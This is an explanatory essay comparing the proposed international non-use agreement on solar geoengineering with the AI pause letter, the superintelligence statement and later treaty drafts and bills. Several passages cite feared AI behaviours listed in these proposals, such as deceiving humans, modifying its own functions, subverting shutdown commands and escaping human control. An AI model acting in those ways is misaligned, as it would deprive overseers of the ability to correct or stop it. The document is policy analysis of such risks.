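# The solar geoengineering non-use campaign and the calls to prohibit superintelligence: a comparison

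## The two campaigns and what they asked for

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate reflection of some sunlight away from the Earth to lower its temperature. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has yet cooled the planet this way or built a superintelligence, and two campaigns want governments to keep it that way. In January 2022 a group of climate scientists and governance scholars proposed an international agreement in which states would commit not to develop or deploy solar geoengineering. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI companies to stop training their most capable systems for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in September 2026 lawmakers in Washington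 and London brought forward bills with the same aim.

Both campaigns cite precedents for forbidding a technology in advance, a less common request than forbidding a product already in use. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering* (2022), the article behind the non-use proposal, cite the moratorium on mining in Antarctica and the bans on developing new biological and chemical weapons. The AI appeal of 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics in a footnote.

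### How solar geoengineering would work

Greenhouse gases warm the Earth by trapping heat that would otherwise escape to space. Solar geoengineering would leave those gases where they are and reduce the sunlight coming in. It differs from carbon dioxide removal, which would take the gas out of the air, although writers sometimes call both "geoengineering". Solar geoengineering is mainly proposed for the whole planet. Some researchers want to brighten the clouds over a single coral reef, but Biermann and colleagues treat such local schemes as different in scale and politics.

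The most discussed form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft or balloons would spread fine reflective particles, sulphates in many proposals, in the stratosphere, which begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up. The particles would cool the surface by scattering part of the incoming sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put enough sulphur into the stratosphere to cool the planet measurably for a year or more.

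The particles do not stay up for long, so somebody would have to keep spraying for as long as the world wanted the cooling. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return very fast. Researchers call this "termination shock", and Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* lists it among the dangers experts have raised, along with damage to the ozone layer and changes in weather patterns. Most knowledge of these effects comes from computer models.

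### Frontier AI, training runs and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in mid-March 2023, was the most capable model that month. It is now far behind the models that companies sell.

A developer produces such a model in a training run. Computers feed the model large amounts of text and other data, check its predictions against what actually comes next, and adjust billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. They repeat this on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute, and it matters politically because an inspector could measure it. Nobody can tell from a model's design, before training it, what it will be able to do. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open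 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes that "more powerful than GPT-4" is a loose phrase, but answers that total computation is "a good proxy" for how powerful a system is, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. It also stresses that few organisations could carry out a run of that size.

Superintelligence, by contrast, is a level of ability, and no one knows how much computation it would take. The definition above follows the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its preamble says that many leading AI companies aim to build such a system within the coming decade, and lists the resulting worries, from people losing their economic usefulness and civil liberties to human extinction. Most of these worries involve a problem of control. Developers train a model rather than write out its behaviour line by line, and the signers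 of the 2023 letter already described systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

### The balloon over Sweden and the non-use agreement

The non-use campaign came soon after a dispute over a balloon experiment. Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, had designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to find out how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere. A balloon would lift a 600-kilogram payload to an altitude of about 20 kilometres. The payload would release calcium carbonate, sulphates or some other material, in quantities far too small to affect the climate, and take measurements in the plume. In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee to oversee the work. It was one of the first bodies to write rules for a particular solar geoengineering experiment.

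The team planned its first flight for June 2021, from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna in northern Sweden. Keutsch's laboratory, the Keutsch Group, said on its website that the flight would test only the steering, power and communications of a new kind of gondola, and that the balloon would carry no particles and no device for releasing them. The group said there had been more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019 alone, so this one would have been physically unremarkable.

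The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of Sweden and the surrounding countries, still objected. Its letter, quoted in the Harvard Crimson, called the plan "a real moral hazard", meaning that the prospect of a technical remedy weakens the will to cut emissions. Environmental groups and the activist Greta Thunberg objected too. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to fly the balloon, consulted experts, stakeholders and the advisory committee and then, in agreement with Harvard, cancelled the flight. The committee wanted a public consultation in Sweden that included Indigenous people before anyone tried again.

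Shaw and Stock report in Harvard's notice, *An Update on SCoPEx*, that the team had suspended work by August 2023 and that Keutsch then gave up the experiment. The announcement came in March 2024. Keutsch spoke of turning to "other innovative research avenues" and expected the balloon platform to be used for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering. Harvard kept its wider Solar Geoengineering Research Program. The Saami Council welcomed the decision, citing, among other reasons, its concerns about the project's ethics and governance.

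The protesters in 2021 had stopped a flight that would have released nothing, because they opposed what it might lead to. The scholars who launched the non-use campaign a few months later reasoned in much the same way. They worried that research programmes and expert reports were turning solar geoengineering into an ordinary climate policy option, a process they called normalisation. In March 2021 a committee of the US National Academies had recommended a national research programme. Biermann and colleagues considered such proposals "cause for alarm" and thought the time to act was before the technology existed.

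Their sixteen-author article appeared in the journal *WIREs Climate Change* on 17 January 2022. The lead author, Frank Biermann, is a political scientist at Utrecht University who studies global environmental governance. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign released an open letter with the article, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. The University of Sydney's *Experts call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2022) reports that 63 senior scholars supported it at the start, including the political theorist David Schlosberg. The climate scholar Mike Hulme, who had published a book against climate engineering in 2014, announced on his website that he had joined. The campaign's site now lists more than 640 scholars as supporters. The list is smaller and more academic than those of the AI petitions, though the campaign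 also invited civil society groups and the public to add their support.

Biermann and colleagues oppose solar geoengineering mainly for political reasons. Deployment would affect every country, and someone would have to decide how much to cool the planet, where and for how long to spray, and who should pay for any harm. They argue that no existing institution could make these decisions fairly or enforce them, and that the states able to build the technology would not hand control of it to the poor countries most exposed to its risks. They add that aerosol injection would probably be cheap, so a few governments could go ahead over everyone else's objections, which economists call the free-driver effect.

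The open letter gives two further grounds: that nobody can ever fully know the risks, and that the hope of a technical rescue would hand governments and industry lobbyists an excuse to delay cutting emissions. It then asks governments for five commitments:

1. to forbid their national funding agencies to support the development of solar geoengineering technologies, at home or through international institutions;
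2. to ban outdoor experiments in areas under their jurisdiction;
3. to refuse patents on such technologies, including supporting ones such as the refitting of aircraft to inject aerosols;
4. not to deploy solar geoengineering technologies that third parties have developed;
5. to object whenever an international institution moves to treat planetary solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

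### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

The first of the AI appeals was addressed to companies. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, and became widely known on 29 March. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with the heads of several AI organisations and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories would not agree to it quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium".

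During the six-month pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, on tracking large stocks of computing power, and on liability for harm. General AI research would continue, as would the use of systems already on the market. The letter's argument was partly about danger and partly about who should decide. It asked whether societies should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make that choice for everyone.

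Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec institute Mila, signed the same day (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The first lists included people who had never signed, because the letter leaked onto social media before its official release and pranksters added names. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, then tightened its checks. The letter's page showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026, somewhat fewer than the more than 33,000 that Gizmodo had reported in 2025, and no laboratory had paused training as the letter asked.

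Some people thought the letter asked for far too little. On 29 March 2023 *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not signed the letter. Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, and has warned about superintelligence for some two decades. He conceded that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but argued that a system much cleverer than its makers, built with anything like present methods, would most likely kill everyone, and that nobody was going to solve that problem in six months. He therefore wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre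 used to break the rules.

That article was one person's view, but an organisation soon took up the same demand. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, and its volunteers have since demonstrated outside the offices of AI companies and lobbied politicians. PauseAI wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public has democratic control over them. The pause letter had instead specified a length of time.

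The Future of Life Institute also later made its demand conditional. Its Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement targets a level of ability that no model had reached, whereas the 2023 pause letter targeted the next generation of models, whatever their abilities. The pause letter called on AI laboratories to act, and on governments to step in if they did not. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition.

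The superintelligence statement drew a much wider range of signers than either of the earlier letters. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now carries under a later date, lists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton from AI research and five Nobel laureates. It also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. By the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* had added three more laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At the launch, the institute also published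 a poll of Americans, 64% of whom thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A campaign's own poll deserves some caution, but it shows how the organisers understood their second condition: they believed the public was already on their side.

Published counts of the statement's signers differ. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) gives more than 800 on the day of release, and the institute's newsletter gave almost 65,000 by the end of that month. The counter on the statement's own site stood at 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A few weeks later, another page of the institute's website showed 134,015. The figure from the statement's own site is safer to use, but a total this large mostly measures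 how widely a petition circulated. The scientists and officials named among the signers are better evidence of who takes the proposal seriously.

The one-sentence appeal did not explain how a ban would work. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had organised a short statement on extinction risk in 2023, reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others criticised this omission, while the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that agreement on the aim would motivate people to work out the details. Three documents have since attempted to provide those details. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI published a model treaty, the MIRI draft agreement, under which states would jointly prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Sanders-Casar bill), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on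 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. In the UK House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of such systems, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

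### Pause, moratorium, prohibition, non-use

These documents use several words for stopping, which differ in how long the stop lasts and who can impose it. A pause is a temporary stop, usually a short one, that the people doing the work can impose on themselves. A moratorium is also temporary, but a government imposes it, or several governments agree on it, for a fixed term or until some condition is met. For example, a separate Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of large AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on safety review, jobs and the environment, one of which would have to expressly end the moratorium. A prohibition forbids an activity outright, with no built-in end, and lasts until somebody repeals or lifts it.

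Non-use is a promise not to use something one could use. In arms control, the promise can be narrow. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Biermann and colleagues used the term more broadly. Their non-use agreement would also cover funding, outdoor experiments and patents, well before there was anything to use. They left open whether it should be "a permanent ban or a temporary moratorium". On its website, the campaign states more bluntly that governments must ban planetary interventions of this kind.

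On the AI side, the pause letter used "pause" for what laboratories should do and "moratorium" for what governments should do if the laboratories refused. Yudkowsky also used "moratorium", but for one with no end date, which is close to a prohibition. The superintelligence statement called for a "prohibition", the strongest of these words, but set two conditions for lifting it. By the ordinary definitions that makes it close to a moratorium, which is what the Center for AI Safety called it. Russell, who signed the statement, described it in the launch press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*,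 from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

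## What each proposal would forbid

A government can stop a technology by withholding research money, forbidding experiments, refusing patents or banning the finished product. The non-use agreement calls for all four. The AI proposals are more varied. The pause letter called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, the MIRI draft agreement would limit the amount of computation used in training, and a Senate bill would halt the construction of data centres. The two bills against superintelligence try to define a prohibited level of ability, which is much harder to write into a statute.

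### The five commitments

Despite the agreement's name, only one of its five commitments concerns use. The others act earlier, or on opinion.

The funding commitment applies at the earliest stage of a technology's development and would cut off only public money. Biermann and colleagues hope that philanthropic foundations and universities would also publicly decline to fund such work, but nothing in the five commitments would compel them to. This matters because private donors paid for much of Harvard's research on solar geoengineering.

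The ban on outdoor experiments would apply to experiments of any size, but not to computer modelling or laboratory work. Biermann and colleagues give SCoPEx, the cancelled Harvard balloon project, as an example of what the agreement would prohibit. Releasing a kilogram of chalk dust at an altitude of 20 kilometres would therefore be illegal, even though nobody expects that amount to cool anything. The ban would apply only in areas under a signatory's jurisdiction, so a team could still fly its balloon over a country that had not signed.

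A patent lets an inventor stop others from copying an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. A government that refuses a patent removes a reason to invest in the device but does not forbid anyone to invent or build it. The commitment to refuse patents could have awkward side effects, since any government could copy a published design free of charge and a company might prefer to keep its design secret.

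The deployment commitment covers only technologies that third parties have developed, which stops a country from buying or hiring what it has agreed not to build. Biermann and colleagues put a broader promise at the core of the agreement, a "mutual assurance" that no signatory will develop or deploy the technology at all. Neither promise would oblige a signatory to stop anyone else from spraying.

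The last commitment, to object in international institutions, does not forbid any physical act. It could apply at any stage, including now, when the technology consists mostly of computer models. Of the five commitments, it most directly addresses the campaign's worry about normalisation.

### What the non-use agreement leaves free

The agreement "would not prohibit atmospheric or climate research as such", and Biermann and colleagues think that research with two possible uses would cause little trouble. They would judge a project by the aim stated in its funding request or research proposal, or by whether it needs a public licence. A chemist could therefore study how particles behave in the stratosphere to understand the ozone layer, but the same measurements would not be exempt if the proposal described them as a step towards cooling the planet. A rule based on purpose is easy to state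 but also easy to evade, since researchers write their own proposals.

None of the five commitments mentions computer modelling. A university could use its own money to simulate aerosol injection without breaking any of them. Whether a national agency could fund the same simulation would depend on whether it counts as "development". A study of how aerosols would affect the monsoon looks like research into a risk, while one that searches for the best latitude and dose looks more like engineering, although both might use the same model. The negotiators of a treaty would have to decide which studies count as development.

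Biermann and colleagues also suggest an exception for local technologies that change surface albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, such as white roofs or reflective sheets on a glacier. Brightening clouds over a coral reef is a harder case, because a cloud is not a surface. Australian researchers have tested this method over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020. Without a second exception, the ban on outdoor experiments could end those trials.

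### Systems "more powerful than GPT-4"

The pause letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody could say exactly which systems those were. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, so other laboratories had no official figure to stay below. GPT-4's test scores were public, but the letter did not say which tests should count, and one model can beat another at mathematics but do worse at translation. A laboratory also learns its model's scores only after training it, which is too late for a pause to prevent the training.

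Training compute, the stand-in that the Future of Life Institute suggested, avoids the last difficulty, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A limit at that figure would have been workable in 2023, but it would have become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Epoch estimates that its training took a little over 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of GPT-4's total, so a limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed it.

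The largest training runs now use far more computation than GPT-4's did. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, some 25 times as many as GPT-4. Models have also become more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can finish half the time. For GPT-4, that was about five minutes. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was more than two hours, and later models have gone well past that. If the letter's limit had become permanent law, it would now forbid training most of the general-purpose models that companies sell.

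### Forbidding a result

The superintelligence statement avoids this kind of ageing because it sets its limit by human ability rather than by the best model available when it was written. But it forbids a result without naming an activity, so a developer about to start a training run cannot tell from the statement whether the run is allowed. If the run produces a superintelligence, the developer will find out too late for the prohibition to help. A law based on the statement would therefore also have to forbid some earlier activity.

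S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill mainly about testing advanced AI systems, defined artificial superintelligence. According to the summary on Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, the definition included long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill counted a system as "advanced" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary issued on 3 September 2026, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. A system would qualify if it showed, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

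The bill itself, introduced on 23 September, sets a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system must exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks; matching it is no longer enough. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also uses the word "exceeds". The bill keeps the alternative test, about disempowering humanity, and adds humanity's destruction to it.

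The change from "match" to "beat" could determine whether the ban covers a model that already exists. On the day the sponsors issued their summary, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition would have outlawed Astra on the day of its launch. The later wording would outlaw it only if it were better than people at most things, which is a stronger claim than Brockman's.

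### Precursor characteristics

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence as well as systems that show what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who examined the text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, counts six on the bill's list. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment would include use inside the company that built it.

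The first characteristic on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

The bill's separate pause would apply to "advanced" systems, which Stan reports are those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 would meet this threshold but fall well short of the one in S. 2938.

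The British proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is a draft by the campaign group ControlAI. Its long title has the same prohibition on "development, deployment, and operation" as the bill that Alex Sobel introduced, but the wording of Sobel's bill may otherwise differ. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence.

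ControlAI then sorts the things that lead to such a system under separate headings and treats them differently:

- *Precursor resources* are measurable inputs. Ministers must list computing capacity as one, and suppliers that ministers designate would have to keep a register of who receives it.
- *Precursor skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. Ministers must list cyberattack, manipulation of people, the acquisition of money, and the development of dangerous technologies such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in these, for example by filtering training data.
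- *Precursor accelerants* are research goals that would bring superintelligence much nearer. Ministers must list automated AI research, and deliberate work on it would be a crime.

A system has one of the listed skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently". It still counts as independent if a person only supplies money or carries out its instructions. The ban would therefore cover an agent that could plan the whole job of designing a poison and hire a chemist, but not a program that helps a chemist design one. According to press reports, the American list has no such requirement.

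The ControlAI draft also treats purpose in the opposite way to the solar campaign. Biermann and colleagues would exempt research that has some other aim. Under the ControlAI draft, a person charged with intentionally working towards superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, or that it was secondary to research for other purposes. This difference is probably unavoidable, because a company could come close to superintelligence while trying to build a better programming assistant, whereas hardly anyone sprays sulphate into the stratosphere while trying to do something else.

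### Limits on arithmetic and on buildings

The MIRI draft agreement relies much less on definitions of ability. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and more than 10²³ operations of post-training, the further training a model gets after the main run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would remain legal, but developers would have to declare them and let inspectors monitor them. These limits are low enough to have ruled out GPT-4, which took about 20 times the 10²⁴ limit, and DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times. GPT-3, the 2020 model behind the early versions of ChatGPT, took about 3 × 10²³ operations and would have been legal under supervision.

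Better methods get more ability from the same computation, so the limits would not be enough on their own. The draft lets a technical body revise them and also restricts research on better training methods for frontier models, training spread over many small computers, and more efficient AI chips. It leaves room for exceptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. In effect, MIRI's researchers would accept a ban on some harmless activity to get limits that an inspector can check.

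Sanders's earlier and blunter bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced on 25 March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reports that Sanders meant the bill to slow the advance of AI. The bill's findings quote both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, but it would not forbid training or any kind of model. It would restrict an input, as the funding and patent commitments do for solar geoengineering, and leave everyone free to use existing data centres.

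A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had equipment typical of AI work, either liquid cooling or 20 kilowatts or more for a single server rack. To keep companies from building elsewhere, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work generally, to any country without comparable laws.

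A clear advantage of limiting inputs is that it is easy to find construction sites and measure megawatts. But the bill would not affect data centres that are already running, and companies could keep using them to train larger models through longer training runs or better methods.

### The objection that the bill outlaws AI already in use

Schlangen's article in Reason makes the sharpest case against the American bill's wording, mostly using evidence from the sponsors. In September, Sanders and Casar said in a press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor characteristics, so by the sponsors' own description the bill would outlaw the models that frontier laboratories are developing today.

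Schlangen concedes that one could argue over the phrase "greatly accelerate". METR had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A court might or might not consider that a great acceleration. The word "automate" has no such qualifier. Schlangen also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

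That last complaint applies to any preventive ban, including the one on releasing chalk dust from a balloon, and people who accept the case for prevention won't find it very persuasive. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. If the press has described the list accurately, it may cover models well below the frontier, because quite small models can write a convincing lie and so might be said to have the capacity to deceive humans.

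Neither sponsor appears to have answered Schlangen directly. Casar had told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke enthusiastically about possible "medical breakthroughs" from AI, according to Roll Call. That answers the broader charge that the bill would stop AI altogether, but does not show that today's leading models would be legal. The sponsors' summary suggests a better reply, since the bill's new AI department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Sanders and Casar give unauthorised cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands as examples. They seem to have expected that developers could repair some offending models and keep them.

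They might also accept the charge. The bill would pause frontier development anyway, and the sponsors cite what current models can do as a reason for passing it. But banning possession of a model that millions of people already use differs from pausing new work, and the sponsors have mostly talked about a pause. By November Casar was proposing a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That would cut the list of precursors to roughly its first item.

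### The objection that the word is too vague

Even a shorter bill would need to define its terms. Schlangen points out that the Sanders-Casar bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. "Superintelligence" is a harder case, because its definitions differ enough that a model could meet one years before it met another. The Future of Life Institute's definition requires a system to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Sanders-Casar bill requires it to beat human performance on most of them, and published accounts of the bill leave unclear whether the human is an average person or the best in the field. Some AI researchers reserve the word for a system more capable than a large organisation of people.

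Politicians have since stretched the word further. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. By the end of that month the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had revised its general AI page, and NIST's *Super intelligence* now uses the term for the agency's ordinary work on testing, guidelines and standards. This makes the public argument harder to follow, though it would not change a definition written into a statute. The same word now covers both the technology Sanders wants to ban and the broader field in which the White House wants to win.

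Some campaigners replied that the one-sentence statement was an agreement on the aim, with details to follow. Casar, in remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, defines superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This definition names the danger, but a regulator could not safely test a finished system for it. ControlAI would leave the central definition broad and let ministers specify the precursors by regulation. An improvement in a precursor skill would be "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would call it a meaningful increase on the evidence available.

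ControlAI's approach seems the most workable of these, but it still relies on a vague standard, because experts disagree about evaluations. A developer facing a criminal charge would want to know the standard before training begins. The compute limits in the MIRI draft are clearer, since anyone can tell whether a run exceeds 10²⁴ operations, but they are a poor guide to whether the resulting model is dangerous. Opponents of solar geoengineering don't have to choose between a vague standard and a poor measure of danger, because the purpose of reflecting sunlight defines the technology and the equipment for doing it at scale has few other uses.

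### Six activities under seven texts

The table applies every text to the same six activities. The climate-model study, which a university funds from its own budget, simulates how stratospheric aerosols affect rainfall. The outdoor release puts a kilogram of particles into the stratosphere to see how they spread. The patent covers a method of refitting aircraft to spray aerosols. The frontier run uses 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model. The protein-design model is a specialised tool for biologists, trained with 10²³ operations. In the self-improvement experiment, a small AI agent chooses, programs and tests changes to its own training, with nobody approving each step. For petitions and drafts, the table shows the result if governments adopted the text as written.

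| Text | Climate-model study | Outdoor aerosol release | Aircraft patent | Frontier training run | Protein-design model | Self-improvement experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use agreement | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pause letter | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Superintelligence statement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear |
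| Sanders-Casar bill | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Sobel bill (ControlAI draft) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden |
| MIRI draft agreement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Data-centre moratorium bill | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The patent office would have to refuse the aircraft patent, but the inventor could still build the equipment, so "forbidden" is slightly too strong a word for that case. The pause letter's prohibition is temporary, as is the Sanders-Casar bill's pause on the frontier training run.

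It is unclear whether the ControlAI draft would forbid the frontier run, because the draft's offences do not depend on a model's size. A court would ask whether the run materially improved a skill such as hacking, and whether the developer had taken the prescribed precautions. General-purpose models have tended to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so a company would find it hard to do the run legally. The same draft would allow the protein-design model because a biologist directs it. The model is too small for the Sanders-Casar bill's pause, but a program that designs useful proteins may also help somebody design a toxin, and the precursor list includes the ability to help with biological weapons.

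The pause letter would allow the self-improvement experiment, which four of the later texts forbid or put in doubt. In March 2023 the signers worried mainly about the size of models. An experiment on a small model counted as ordinary research, which the letter expressly exempted.

The last row of the table is true only of existing computers. The data-centre bill could prevent a climate scientist from getting a new one, because its test of power and cooling applies whatever the machine is for. The largest American government supercomputers, which run climate models among other things, draw more than 20 megawatts and use liquid cooling. Under the bill, nobody could build another like them or upgrade the existing ones until Congress ended the moratorium.

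## Whether research could continue, and what would end the ban

Critics of both campaigns complain that a ban on a technology also stops people from finding out whether they still need the ban. How much that matters depends on how long the ban would last and what would end it.

| Text | How long it lasts | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use agreement | Left open | No condition named | Presumably the states that signed |
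| Pause letter | At least six months | The passage of time | Not stated |
| Superintelligence statement | Until two conditions hold | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not stated |
| Sanders-Casar bill: superintelligence | Permanently | Repeal | Congress |
| Sanders-Casar bill: advanced AI | Temporarily | Federal safety rules | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
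| Data-centre moratorium bill | Open-ended | A law that expressly ends it | Congress |
| MIRI draft agreement | Potentially decades | Reliable control of superintelligence, among other suggested conditions | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China |

The pause on advanced AI in the Sanders-Casar bill has the most concrete ending, but that ending depends on a department that does not exist yet. Roll Call reports that once the department had issued its rules, companies would submit plans before developing a system and would need final approval before releasing it to the public. If a later Congress refused to fund the department, the pause could last for years. Ending the pause would not legalise systems with the precursor characteristics, because the bill bans those separately. The ban on superintelligence could end only through repeal, however strong the evidence of safety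 became.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the MIRI draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the halt to last until researchers have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They suggest that lifting it might require a years-long record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard the problem is and governments could always end the halt early.

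### The argument from lost knowledge

Supporters of solar geoengineering research fear that the non-use agreement would leave future governments to decide in ignorance. They expect warming to continue, along with pressure to act quickly. Some government may want to start spraying particles after a run of lethal heatwaves, for example. Other governments would then have to join it, oppose it or bargain over the dose. To do any of these, they would need to know how much cooling a tonne of particles produces and how it affects rainfall and the ozone layer. Scientists need years to work that out, so research that began only in a crisis would come too late.

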